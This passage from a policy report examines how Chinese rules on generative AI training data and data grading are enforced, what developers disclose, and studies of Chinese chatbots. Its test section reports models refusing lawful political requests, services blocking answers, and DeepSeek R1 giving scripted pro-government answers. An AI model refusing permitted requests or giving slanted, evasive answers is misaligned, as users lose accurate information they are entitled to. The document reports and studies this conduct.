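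Zhejiang's internet office examined companies' training data and filters, and had the companies make their models better at judging meaning and rerun tests more often. DeepSeek added anomaly-detection software to its data collection and cleaning to keep out malicious samples. Both measures concern the safety and content of the data.

The campaign affected small companies mainly through the filing rules. Zhu and Lü describe a company that had put a filed model's question-answering function into its own product and assumed the model's filing covered the product. The local internet office disagreed and told the company to correct the problem and either file or register. Zhu and Lü say this was not an isolated case.

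The second phase turned to what people were making with AI. 羊城派's *网信办督促豆包、元宝、千问等大模型整改，AI乱象整治已清理违规信息561万余条* (2026) lists seven types of typical case, including fake disaster footage, "undressing" tools used on images of minors, and AI avatars that impersonated other people in sales livestreams. None involved training data. Regulators also told the companies behind the leading chatbots, including ByteDance's Doubao, Tencent's Yuanbao and Alibaba's Qwen, to check their own systems for content harmful to minors. The article mentions no fines against these companies.

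The September totals, supposedly for the whole campaign, are 5.61 million items of content removed and 2,400 sites and apps taken down. These are lower than the July totals for the first phase alone, which were more than 6 million items and 14,000 products. Either the September totals cover only the second phase or the two sets count different things.

### How many cases turn on grading

| Rule broken | Reported cases | Role of data grading |
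|---|---|---|
| Duty to file or register | Priority of the 2026 campaign; part of the 14,000 products | None |
| Limits on content and labelling | Most of both campaigns' other cases | None |
| Safety of training data | Nine datasets removed; Zhejiang's checks; a target in 2025 | None stated |
| Accuracy of bank statistics and reports | 386 penalties in the first half of 2026 | None |
| Bank data security | 55 penalties to May 2026; four central bank fines in September | Possible, but not named |
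| Graded authorisation for consumer information | Frequent up to 2024, no total | Indirect, through staff access |
| Handling of personal information | Didi, 2022 | None stated |

No penalty in this record was openly imposed for putting data in the wrong tier, and none connects a dataset's tier with model training. The graded authorisation cases come closest. The row on bank data security may include a few grading cases, because a short decision that cites "data security management rules" could refer to almost any duty. The four fines of September 2026 would be a good place for a journalist to start.

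An obvious innocent explanation for the lack of cases is that regulators are still telling companies how to grade their data, so they can hardly fine many of them for misgrading it. A company's duties on important data mostly begin once a regulator has confirmed that it holds some, and several sectors still lack a public list of such data. The guide for financial information services, which sets numerical thresholds, is only a few months old, so any penalties under it will probably come in 2027 or later.

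### Enforcing the standards in a fast market

The CSET translators doubt that the stricter parts of GB/T 45654 can be enforced while companies compete so hard and replace their models so quickly, and the official record gives this some support. In September and October 2026 the CAC accepted 133 new filings but recorded a change to the details of only one existing service. With more than a thousand services on file, many more than one must have received a new model version in those two months. Under GB/T 45654, providers should carry out a new in-house assessment after an important update, so they may well have assessed these updates, but the CAC would not necessarily have seen the assessments.

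The number of unlicensed products also suggests weak control. The 14,000 products in the first phase of the 2026 campaign were about nine times the number of services then filed or registered. Some of them did have filings, since the total includes sites and agents that broke other rules, but many companies evidently launched products before dealing with the regulator.

Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, published *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* when TC260 released its 2024 document. The article called the ban on public services built on unfiled foundation models "a big deal", "if it's really enforced", because many Chinese startups relied on Meta's Llama 2. By August 2026, Zhu and Lü were writing that a company hosting an unfiled open-source model should consider filing the service itself, which looks more like a review than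 a ban.

The evidence that enforcement works is mostly about access to the market. Huawei's app store now checks for a filing before it lists a generative AI app, so a company that skips the procedure loses customers even if no official notices. Registrations rose from 49 in March and April to 224 in September and October, after a campaign against unregistered apps had begun. More apps and better legal advice may account for part of the rise, but it is also what we would expect to see if enforcement were working.

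Companies also helped set the thresholds. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Huawei Cloud and MiniMax are among the bodies that drafted GB/T 45654, and they are unlikely to have agreed to tests they expected to fail. China Daily quotes Shen Juncheng, a MiniMax employee, praising a policy environment that gives equal weight to development and governance. Someone with the same name is listed among the standard's main drafters, so the praise is probably not impartial.

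The rules on output and filing seem easier to enforce than the rules on training data. An official can ask a live chatbot a hundred awkward questions in an afternoon and look up its filing number in a minute, and there have been thousands of cases under these rules. Nobody outside the company can see the training corpus, so enforcing the rules on sources, consent and copyright depends on records the developer keeps and samples it often draws itself. Competition makes this worse, because a rival that skips checks on its corpus gets a cheaper model sooner and is unlikely to be caught.

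Grading is even harder to police. An inspector with the entire corpus could count the obscene pages in a sample, but checking the grades would mean assessing the harm a leak of each dataset might do. No filing document contains the developer's own assessment for comparison.

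## What Chinese developers disclose about their training data

Filings stay with the regulator, so outsiders mostly have to rely on what Chinese developers publish about how they handle data. This includes technical reports that engineers write for other engineers, statements that lawyers and policy staff write for users and officials, and, for companies that sell shares in Hong Kong, required warnings to investors about anything that could seriously hurt the business. If data grading had a large effect on training, we might expect some sign of it in these documents.

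### Technical reports

A technical report usually gives the size of the training corpus in tokens, the words or fragments of words that a model reads. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 14.8 trillion tokens for the V3 model from DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company whose models anyone can download.

DeepSeek's engineers treat data preparation mainly as a question of quality. *DeepSeek pretrain data* (2025), a blog post summarising the company's papers, describes how they remove duplicates, discard text that carries little information, and then remix the rest so that the corpus covers a wide range of material. The Chinese standards use "filtering" to mean removing unlawful content, which a quality filter does not necessarily do. It would keep a well-written essay calling for the overthrow of the Party, for example.

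Alibaba says it trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects, and labelled more than 30 trillion tokens for traits including educational value, subject and safety. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, says that for GLM-4.5 it sorted crawled web pages by quality, dropped the worst and used the best more than once. Moonshot says it trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens.

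Alibaba's subject labels are close to what Chinese law calls classification, and they show that a developer can sort trillions of tokens by machine. Grading would also require labeling data by the harm a leak could do, which is much harder to judge from a single passage. A reader can't work out the share of foreign data from the number of languages, because the rule on foreign data depends on where the data comes from.

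DeepSeek gave more detail on V3's sources in a supplement to its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, a reasoning model built on V3. According to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, which quotes the supplement, the company pre-trained V3 only on "plain web pages and e-books" and did not deliberately add AI-generated text, though it noticed that some of the pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models.

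This probably does not breach GB/T 45652. The standard's rule on recording AI-generated text applies to fine-tuning data that a developer collects from an AI service, and a crawler picked up these answers by accident. But it shows that a developer has little control over what enters a corpus of this size. If DeepSeek could not keep out chatbot answers, it could easily have missed a leaked table of important data.

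Stanford CRFM, a research centre on large AI models, publishes an index that scores developers on how much they disclose. DeepSeek earned four points on the first fifteen indicators, which all concern data. It got two for explaining how and why it generated synthetic data for R1, and two for saying what its filters remove and why. It scored zero on naming its main public datasets, its licensed sources and its crawler. DeepSeek's documentation for an earlier model mentions "self-collected data respecting robots.txt" (the robots protocol), but a user who asked for the crawler's name on GitHub got no reply. Without the name, website owners can't check their server logs to see whether the crawler obeyed robots.txt.

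The closest thing to evidence on foreign data is DeepSeek's use of Common Crawl, an American non-profit's archive of web pages, for its mathematics model. An assessor could read GB/T 45654 as counting the archive as one foreign source or as treating each page according to its original website.

### DeepSeek's statement of September 2025

In September 2025 DeepSeek published an explanation of how its models work and what it trains them on. The South China Morning Post noted that Beijing was stepping up oversight of the industry at the time. The two national standards on training data were already public and would take effect that November. TC260's 2024 document had also called on chatbot providers to tell users about the limits of their service and to summarise the models and algorithms behind it, and DeepSeek's statement roughly does this.

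DeepSeek says it pre-trains its models mainly on public information from the internet and data licensed from other companies. This is hard to reconcile with "plain web pages and e-books" unless the licensed data consists of e-books or was used for other models. The company has not said which.

Much of DeepSeek's statement is about personal information. The company says that pre-training does not need any, and that it excludes items such as credit card numbers, screens out what it can of the rest, and runs tests before training. For fine-tuning, its researchers produce question-and-answer pairs, a small portion of which may be based on user input. DeepSeek says it anonymises that input and lets users opt out.

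| Subject | What DeepSeek has disclosed |
|---|---|
| Sources | Web pages, e-books and licensed data, without a list of sites or suppliers |
| Scale | 14.8 trillion tokens for V3 |
| Fine-tuning data | Question-and-answer pairs from its research team, some possibly based on user input |
| Content filtering | Five kinds of content removed, without error rates |
| Personal information | Screening and tests before training, without results |
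| Share of foreign data | Not in the statement |
| Grade of the data | Not in the statement |

DeepSeek's statement does not mention core data, important data or grading. When the company promises to obey the law on training data, it names intellectual property, trade secrets and personal privacy, but not data security. We can infer little about its practice from this omission, because the statement is for users, who care more about their chats than about a catalogue of important data, and because the company trains its base models mostly on public text, which would nearly always be general data.

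The list of filters is a better example of selective disclosure. In its English text, DeepSeek says it removes hate speech, pornography, violence, spam and material that may infringe copyright. It does not mention incitement to subvert the state or harm to the national image, though GB/T 45654, a standard DeepSeek helped to draft, counts both as illegal and unhealthy information. DeepSeek runs a public chatbot in China, so it almost certainly filters political content as well, which is the filter foreign readers would find most objectionable.

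DeepSeek also says that a trained model does not store copies of its training data, which would support grading the weights lower than the data. But language models do memorise some passages, especially ones that appear many times. DeepSeek says it takes measures to stop personal information from appearing in answers to other users, which would be unnecessary if a model could never reproduce its training data. The statement includes no results from attempts to extract training data.

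The other claim is that anonymising user input protects the people who typed it. Anonymising may satisfy privacy law, but, as with the hospital records, it would not necessarily lower the grade of a large set of chats about illness.

### What MiniMax told investors

Two Chinese model developers listed in Hong Kong in the same week of January 2026. Zhipu priced its shares at HK$116.20, valuing the company at HK$51.8 billion, and was due to start trading on 8 January, according to Caixin's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025). MiniMax, a Shanghai company known for its video generator Hailuo and companion app Talkie, was due to follow a day later, according to Caixin's *MiniMax Kicks Off $540 Million Hong Kong IPO Amid AI Gold Rush* (2026).

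Companies usually play down their problems in publicity, but in the risk section of a listing document they try to mention every problem that might matter, because investors who were not warned can sue. MiniMax therefore told investors that its training data might include text, video, images and audio "without all required third-party consent", and that a court could make it pay damages or remove the data and retrain its models. It also said that others might accuse it of scraping websites against their terms of service.

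Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery had already sued MiniMax in California in September 2025 over videos and images of their characters made with Hailuo. MiniMax told investors that in the worst case it could owe US$75 million, based on the maximum of US$150,000 per work for about 500 works.

MiniMax's risk factors run to more than fifty pages but contain no warning about important data, data grading or the filing of generative AI services. The Data Security Law appears once, in a passage that follows Article 7 of the Interim Measures almost clause by clause. That passage is legal boilerplate and does not show how the company chooses its data.

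The simplest explanation for the gap is that the fines are small. The maximum fine for neglecting important data is 2 million yuan, about US$280,000. The studios' worst-case claim is more than 250 times as large, and MiniMax lost US$512 million in the first nine months of 2025. On that scale, a data-grading fine hardly merits a paragraph of disclosure. An order to suspend the business would matter more, but regulators reserve that for serious cases.

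Money is a weaker explanation for the missing warning about filing, since a public chatbot without a filing can lose access to the Chinese market. However, prospectuses usually describe the rules and the company's permits in other chapters, so the missing warning shows only that MiniMax did not present filing as a major risk, which a company that already had its filings would have little reason to do.

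Secrecy is another possible explanation. MiniMax told investors that rules in force since March 2023 require Chinese companies to protect confidential information when they list abroad. A developer that had trained on a ministry's unpublished data might not be allowed to tell foreign investors about it. There is no sign that this applies to MiniMax, which makes consumer products, but a prospectus could omit the cases in which grading matters most.

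MiniMax also did not discuss the State Council's threshold of 10 million people. By September 2025 its products had served a total of more than 200 million users in over 200 countries and regions, which suggests that the company needed to check whether it had crossed the threshold. The total does not prove that it had, because many of those people used its apps outside China and their data may never have been processed there.

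### Developers as drafters of the standards

Several of these companies helped write the rules they describe. The Standardization Administration of China lists 41 drafting organisations for GB/T 45654 and 28 for GB/T 45652, its *Cybersecurity technology—Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025).

| Developer | GB/T 45654 (services) | GB/T 45652 (training data) |
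|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Yes | Yes |
| Baidu | Yes | Yes |
| Kuaishou | Yes | Yes |
| 01.AI | Yes | Yes |
| ModelBest | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | Yes | No |
| MiniMax | Yes | No |
| Zhipu | No | No |
| Moonshot | No | No |

A company on the list may not have had much influence. Chinese standards tend to put the main contributors first, and state-backed institutes head both lists. For GB/T 45654, DeepSeek is seventeenth and MiniMax thirty-ninth. The standard builds on TC260's 2024 document, which already contained the 5% limit on bad content in a source, so neither company's presence on the 2025 list shows that it chose the limit.

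One reading of the lists is that companies joined the drafting to learn early what regulators wanted, then changed how they collected and filtered data to fit the standards. The timing of DeepSeek's statement fits this reading, as does its coverage of licences, users' consent and safety data, all subjects of GB/T 45654.

The standards may instead record what companies were already doing. Developers everywhere remove duplicates, pornography and spam, because training on them makes a model worse or harder to sell. They also teach models to refuse dangerous requests. Engineers from Baidu or Alibaba could have described their existing methods to the committee, which then recommended those methods.

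The second reading seems right for the ordinary requirements, such as filtering by keyword and sampling the labelled data, but much less plausible for those peculiar to China. Without the rules, an engineer trying to make a model better at mathematics would not add domestic data merely because other data came from abroad, and a developer would have no reason to write fifty test questions on each of the political risks. If regulation changed practice, it most likely did so on these points, which DeepSeek's statement does not discuss.

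Neither reading suggests that the data tiers had much effect. A committee that included most of China's large developers could have asked for training data to be labeled with its legal grade, but it asked only for a written strategy that contains grading rules. The companies may have resisted, or the drafters may have thought other laws already covered the matter, but the lists of names don't show which.

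### Signs of change since 2023

It is hard to show that practice changed after the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, because there are few earlier disclosures to compare with. MiniMax began developing models only in 2022, and DeepSeek was founded in 2023. Nearly everything these companies have published about their data came after the Measures took effect.

DeepSeek clearly disclosed more about its training data over the course of 2025. Blankvoort and Dingemanse (2025), who assess how open AI models are, wrote in January that its models were at best "open weights", because the company kept both its pre-training data and its instruction-tuning data private. By the end of September it had named two broad kinds of source, described its filters and explained how it used chats, though the datasets are still private. Chinese regulation may have caused the change, but so may foreign pressure,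 since Italy's privacy regulator had restricted the chatbot in January, or requests for more detail from a scientific journal's reviewers.

More disclosure also carries risks. Naming the e-books could lead to a lawsuit like the one against MiniMax, and publishing the mix of sources would help competitors copy the model. A developer can avoid both risks by writing only that it uses "publicly available" data and filters it carefully, whether or not it filters well.

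Clause 6.1(c) of GB/T 45652 requires a developer that fine-tunes a model in several rounds to record and publish when it changed the fine-tuning data in each past version and what it changed. This might have led to more disclosure, but the matching check only has the assessor confirm that the record exists, so a developer can pass without publishing it.

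## What tests of Chinese models show

Outsiders cannot see the full training corpora of Chinese models, but they can question the models and download some of the open datasets used to train them. Researchers have done a good deal of both since 2025, mostly to study censorship and propaganda. Their results clearly show that Chinese models withhold political content, but they are less clear about which stage of development causes this and reveal almost nothing about data grading.

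### Where content can be lost

A Chinese chatbot may give a useless answer to a question about the 1989 Tiananmen protests for several reasons. Censors may have deleted the relevant text before the developer could collect it, or people may have been afraid to write it. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, call the effect of training on the text that remains "censorship bias". The developer may also have filtered the subject out of its training data, trained the model to avoid it, or added separate software that blocks it.

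| Where content is lost | What happens | Test that can isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Available text | Censorship shapes the pages before a crawler arrives | Train copies of one model on different texts and compare their answers |
| Filtering before training | The developer deletes text from its corpus | Compare the corpus before and after cleaning |
| Fine-tuning | The developer trains the model to refuse or to recite a set answer | Run the weights without the service, and compare them with a version from before fine-tuning |
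| Filters on the service | Separate software blocks a question or an answer | Compare the hosted service with the weights, or record what the server sends |

Most studies send questions to a model over the internet and count the refusals. That count measures the combined effect of everything in the table.

### The same questions to Chinese and foreign models

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in Chinese and English. Four models were Chinese (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Baidu's Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) and five were American (versions of GPT and Llama). The questions came from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events censored on social media.

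In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. DeepSeek's answers were also completely wrong about 22% of the time, against 6% to 10% for the GPT models, though BaiChuan and ChatGLM did no worse than GPT. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

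If Chinese-language training text fully explained the refusals, the models should have refused far more often in Chinese than in English. They did refuse more in Chinese, but the difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. The gap between the two groups narrowed on 30 less sensitive questions, so the Chinese models were not just worse at answering. ChatGLM refused least of the Chinese models and was the only one based on a version from before the Interim Measures took effect. This is consistent with regulation raising refusals, but it is only one model, and Pan and Xu note that its academic origins could also explain the result. They caution that their study is observational and does not show that regulation caused the refusals. Most of the models date from 2023.

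A newer study, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), is better designed to separate the effect of politics from general caution. It used 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, plus 12 non-political controls. Only the city names and the word for the government changed, so the same petition could be set in China, a foreign democracy or an invented country. The study tested four Chinese models, including Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6, four American models, and two small models with downloadable weights.

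In English, the Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set abroad and 28.5% of those set in the invented country. Kimi planned a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it directed the user to official channels. Missing knowledge cannot explain this refusal, since Kimi could plan the Canadian petition.

The models also refused 60% of requests that involved organising people, compared with 33% of requests that only expressed an opinion. The gap was similar when the activity supported the government. This pattern matches the filing rules, which single out services with a capacity for "social mobilisation". The models refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone, even though three of the four could usually tell criticism from mobilisation when asked to classify the requests.

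Two of the study's results complicate comparisons between countries. The American models also refused 23% of the requests set in China and none of those set abroad, so they are not a neutral baseline. The gap in refusal rates between Chinese and American models was 18 percentage points larger for political requests than for other harmful requests, but this difference could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.24), and it disappeared when Liu and colleagues left out two of the American models.

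The Chinese models gave evasive or heavily qualified answers to 23% of the political requests in Chinese, compared with 2% in English. Counting only outright refusals would miss these answers. Liu and colleagues counted blocks by the provider's software as refusals, and say their design cannot separate the effects of training data, fine-tuning and service filters.

### Blocks on the service and refusals in the weights

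Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) examined the service filters directly in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*. In March 2025 they asked five Chinese chatbots 80 questions in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, five times each, and recorded both what appeared on screen and what the server sent.

| Service | Questions blocked at least once, out of 240 |
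|---|---|
| Baidu's chatbot | 186 |
| Kimi | 117 |
| DeepSeek | 88 |
| Qwen | 62 |
| Doubao | 14 |

The services blocked some questions before the model ran and cut off some answers partway through. Baidu, Kimi and DeepSeek also stopped some requests after a web search. Four of the five services blocked the same questions on nearly every run. Blocks on answers were much less consistent. Only 29 of 349 recurred in all five runs, presumably because the model worded its answer differently each time.

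When the researchers asked who leads China, Qwen's server sent a correct answer naming Xi Jinping, but the screen then showed a content warning instead. The model could still give the answer after data collection, filtering and fine-tuning, and only the service removed it.

All five companies work under the same content rules, yet Baidu's chatbot blocked thirteen times as many questions as Doubao, so much seems to depend on how each company applies the rules. The study did not count bland or evasive answers from the model itself, so the low count does not show that Doubao is the most open service. The researchers chose questions to trigger blocks, had no foreign service for comparison, and describe their results as a snapshot of products that change quickly. They also tested from outside mainland China, and users inside it might see different results.

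*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's R1 still censors political subjects when people run the weights on their own machines. The study collected about 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored but that three American models did not treat as harmful. In 97% of cases R1 gave a stock answer favourable to China, and in the rest it refused outright. Either way, it skipped the reasoning it normally writes before an answer.

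Skipping the reasoning suggests that fine-tuning taught R1 a set response, since a model with too little training data on a subject would probably still reason its way to a poor answer. Naseh and colleagues more cautiously attribute the behaviour to choices made somewhere in training or alignment. R1's refusal rate cannot be calculated from their figures, because they kept only prompts that it censored.

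Newer models seem to combine the two methods. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a benchmark on influence campaigns, measures how often models comply with prompts that use harmless political claims and prompts that use claims critical of China. Moonshot's Kimi K3 complied 64 percentage points less often with the critical prompts. Moonshot's own filter blocked 55 of the 200 critical prompts, which could account for at most 27.5 points of that gap, so the model itself must have declined many of the others. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of the harmless prompts and 18% of the critical ones.

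### What the corpora contain

State influence can reach a model through ordinary web pages, without any action by the developer. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus built from Common Crawl, for text that overlapped heavily with news scripted or curated by the Chinese state. They found 3.1 million matching documents, or 1.64% of the total. The share reached 24% among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions.

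The researchers then continued training Llama 2, an American model that had seen little Chinese text, on three kinds of Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 articles scripted by the state, it gave answers more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model did almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news and random web pages had weaker effects. Because the researchers controlled the training text, this is the best evidence that the text itself can cause slant.

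American commercial models show a similar slant. Nine human raters compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions about China in Chinese and English, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75% of the time. OpenAI does not file its models with the CAC or follow Chinese training standards, so those rules cannot be the reason. A Chinese model may therefore praise the Party partly because of the web text in its training data, which makes slant weaker evidence of the AI rules' effect than a blocked answer. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how closely their experiment resembles commercial training and could not test a large model trained without state media.

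Filtering before training is the hardest stage to study, because researchers need access to the corpus. In *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined 11 open corpora and six yearly samples of Common Crawl's Chinese pages. They took a small sample of each, extracted the most frequent character strings, and used a fine-tuned model to sort these into normal content and five kinds of "pollution": pornography, gambling, gaming, video sites and meaningless phrases.

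Pollution made up 79.5% of the strings in the February 2026 sample of Common Crawl, and pornography alone made up 68.7%. Among the open corpora, pollution ranged from 83.4% in OSCAR, a multilingual collection, to 0.5% in WuDao, a Chinese one. The five cleanest corpora, all below 1%, were built from selected Chinese sources or with quality filters. WuDao dates from 2021, two years before the Interim Measures, so Chinese developers did not need the AI rules to make them remove pornography.

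These percentages do not show which corpora would pass the 5% limit on illegal and unhealthy information in each source. That limit applies to sampled items, and one spam page can repeat the same phrase hundreds of times. Some of the pollution, such as advertising for games, may not count as illegal or unhealthy. Zhang and colleagues say that their method cannot detect political bias or personal information. Checking whether a developer deletes political text before training would require its corpus before and after cleaning.

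### Why silence on graded data proves little

Tests can detect censorship because the testers know the right answer and a foreign model will usually give it. Neither condition holds for most important data. For example, a Chinese model can't give last Tuesday's hourly load on a provincial power grid, but GPT and Claude can't either, because the operator never published it. A test would not show whether the operator withheld the figures because of their grade or for commercial reasons.

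An outright refusal is no more helpful. If a chatbot refuses to estimate the traffic around a barracks, the cause could be a filter for national security questions, even if the developer never held any traffic data.

If the tiers change a model, they probably do so by keeping data from the developer or by making the developer leave it out of training. Outsiders can study these two stages least, and most of the evidence of censorship comes instead from fine-tuning and service filters.

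A model's correct answers would be more informative than its failure to answer. If it reliably gave unpublished figures that matched a grid operator's records, the data must have reached the developer despite its grade. But the tester would need the records to check the answers, and would then hold important data.

### A test that could detect the tiers

A better test would compare sector skills in Chinese and foreign models of similar general ability. A November 2025 evaluation by CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, includes a plausible pair. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 89.3% on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of academic knowledge, and GPT-5 scored 89.8%. Kimi followed about 26% of the Party's talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% in English. Heavy political control evidently doesn't prevent a model from doing well on general knowledge, so a gap in industrial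 or medical skill would need another explanation.

Testers could give both models tasks from fields that hold a lot of important data, such as diagnosing a fault from a power station's maintenance log, and tasks of similar difficulty from fields that hold little. The tasks should test skills rather than knowledge of unpublished facts, because an answer key containing such facts would itself be sensitive. If the Chinese model fell behind only on the first group, the cause could be grading, but it could also be trade secrecy, poor record-keeping, or American developers' willingness to pay more for industrial data.

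Comparing models over time would remove some of these problems. The guide for financial information services introduced its thresholds in June 2026, so testers could compare versions of the same Chinese models from before and after that date, using foreign models to allow for general progress. If the Chinese models improved more slowly than the foreign ones only on the kinds of financial analysis that rely on newly graded data, that would be fairly strong evidence of an effect. It may be too early for this test, since developers can still train on data they collected before the guide.

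None of these research teams tried either comparison. CAISI's exam scores come closest, but such exams mostly cover published knowledge, which would nearly all be general data. Even a clear gap would not show why the data was missing. To learn that, researchers would need records of developers' requests for data and the reasons hospitals, banks or factories gave for refusing.

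## Graded data in deployed systems and across borders

The data tiers can affect an institution that uses a model even if it never trains one. A bank that buys a model has to decide which files the model may read and whose machines will hold them. If anyone outside China can see the model's answers, the bank also has to consider the export rules. The tier matters more when a model is used than it does in the standards on training data, because many of the duties on important data depend on who receives it.

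### Keeping the model close to the data

Suppose an engineer at a provincial grid company pastes maintenance logs into a public chatbot to get a summary, and the regulator has confirmed those logs as important data. Her company has then provided important data to the chatbot's operator. The State Council's regulation requires the company to assess the recipient first and bind it by contract. Few companies do this for a free app whose terms a user accepts with one click. The operator may store the text, and may train on it unless she has opted out. If its servers are abroad, she has also exported the logs.

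The company avoids most of this by running a downloadable model on its own servers, because nobody else then receives the logs. In a closed cloud, where a contractor runs the model for one client, the company still has to assess the contractor and sign a contract, but it can inspect that firm. A hospital has similar reasons to keep its model in-house, but the strongest is usually that patient records are sensitive personal information, whatever their grade.

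Many systems built on in-house models search a knowledge base, a store of the institution's documents, before they answer. If the software can read the whole store, a clerk can use it to get the contents of a file she has no permission to open. The institution therefore has to restrict each search to what the user may see, and it can't do that until someone has labelled the files. This is probably the most practical use of grading in deployment.

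Measures in force since 20 August 2026 add detail to the yearly risk assessment of important data. Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, reports that holders must repeat the assessment if a major change in the data's security could cause harm. Connecting a language model to the grid company's logs would seem to be such a change. For general data, the measures only encourage an assessment every three years.

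### What the government asks of its own offices

The official text that deals most directly with data grading in deployed models applies only to government bodies. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), issued with the state planning commission, call for the data involved in government models to be managed by category and grade. Departments should supervise training data, fine-tuning data and knowledge bases, and keep a ledger of the source, type and amount of each.

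The guidelines also contain the clearest official warning about what staff may type into a model. Departments must keep state secrets, work secrets and "sensitive information" out of unclassified models, and install technical guardrails to enforce this. They must also guard against leaks that arise when someone combines sensitive items. The national standard grades a collection higher than its parts for the same reason. The guidelines never mention core or important data and don't define "sensitive information", so an official with a file of unpublished crop statistics would have to guess whether the ban covers it. The guidelines give companies no such instruction, and the limit on what companies may enter comes mainly from the transfer rules.

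Provinces and central ministries may host models centrally and offer them to lower levels over the government's own network. Counties should in principle use models from the level above and not build their own. The guidelines give security as one reason, since scattered systems are harder to protect, but they also cite "model silos" and wasted resources. A county office that uses a closed provincial system may therefore be following a rule meant to save resources as much as to protect data. For work that involves no secrets or sensitive information, the guidelines favour computing power and models on the open internet.

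### What the documented deployments show

Local governments began using large models before these guidelines. The *Research Report on Governance Modernization in the Digital Age*, from the state-run think tank CAICT, lists more than 50 models that provincial and local governments had deployed.

Shenzhen's municipal government has published a list of planned uses that gives more detail on individual projects. In one, a model would read medical invoices and itemised hospital bills through the city's work-injury benefit system and identify treatments unrelated to the injury. The model would have access to health data, which is sensitive personal information, but the entry does not include a grade for it. Another project would give round-the-clock legal advice on labour disputes to about 500,000 workers, employers and their representatives, and help officials monitor cases and spot risks.

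These examples show what officials want models to do and which records the models would need. They are weak evidence on grading, because a list meant to encourage other cities to copy a project need not describe how anyone graded the data. They are also a poor guide to banks and factories, because government offices work under secrecy discipline that most companies do not, and companies may prefer not to publicise which internal records their models can read.

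### Public services and internal use

Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies, research institutes and other organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. In Shenzhen's labour project, the advice service would fall under the Measures but the monitoring tool would not, even if both used the same model and case files.

| Duty | Chatbot open to the public | Model for staff only |
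|---|---|---|
| Filing or registration | Yes | No |
| Content limits under the Interim Measures | Yes | No |
| Protection of important data | Yes | Yes |
| Personal information rules | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly risk assessment, if the data is important | Yes | Yes |

It is unclear whether a hospital assistant that only registered patients can use, or a bank's chatbot for corporate clients, counts as a public service. Anyone can become a patient, so the hospital's assistant looks public. The bank has a better argument that its chatbot is not public, since it chooses its clients, but a cautious lawyer would probably advise it to ask the local internet office.

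Other rules narrow the exemption. Under the government guidelines, departments should use only filed models for common tasks such as drafting documents, even though the drafts stay inside the office. The banking regulator's 2026 opinions also require models brought in from outside to have passed filing. A company that is exempt from filing may therefore still have to buy filed models under its sector's rules.

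The government guidelines allow departments to train their own models on specialised data for work such as law enforcement or predicting market risks. These models are the most likely to learn from important data, and if only staff use them, nobody has to file them. We would therefore expect a lack of graded data in the filing records even if such training were common.

### When important data may leave China

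Important data from China needs a CAC security assessment before it goes abroad. The procedure has four steps:

1. The company identifies what it believes to be important data and declares it to its regulator.
2. The regulator confirms the grade by notifying the company or publishing the decision.
3. If the company wants to keep exporting the data, it applies for an assessment through the provincial internet office within two months.
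4. The CAC decides whether the export would endanger national security or the public interest. An approval lasts three years, and the company can apply to extend it.

The second step matters most because of a rule the CAC introduced in March 2024. Under Article 2 of its provisions on cross-border data flows, a company need not submit data for assessment as important data unless an authority has told the company that the data is important or publicly listed it as such. Xinhua's *China issues regulations on cross-border data flows* (2024) reported the same wording in English. Previously, a company unsure of its data's grade had to choose between a slow application and the risk of a penalty.

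IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warned that the rule does not free companies from identifying and declaring their important data. China Briefing's *Cross-Border Data Transfers Official Q&A (II)* (2025) summarises answers the CAC published in May 2025 on the consequences for companies. A company that fails to identify important data commits no violation if its sector has no standard for identifying it and no authority has told the company to declare it. A company that exports important data without an assessment goes unpunished if nobody has notified it that the data is important or published the data as important. So a company in a sector with a clear standard can break the duty to declare and still escape punishment for the export.

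What counts as publishing is less clear. The 2026 guide for financial information services classifies the transactions of more than a million users as important data, but nobody has published a decision on any particular company's files. A company could argue that it may export its files until it is told otherwise. A regulator might reply that companies can apply the threshold themselves, so no separate notice is needed. Chambers warns that companies may send important data abroad without knowing it because designation is so patchy. It expects regulators to treat high-technology data with security relevance, such as data on supply-chain chokepoints, as important.

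The CAC has said that once notice arrives, it will not extend the two-month period, even for complicated exports (Zhou, *China's Cross-Border Data Transfer*).

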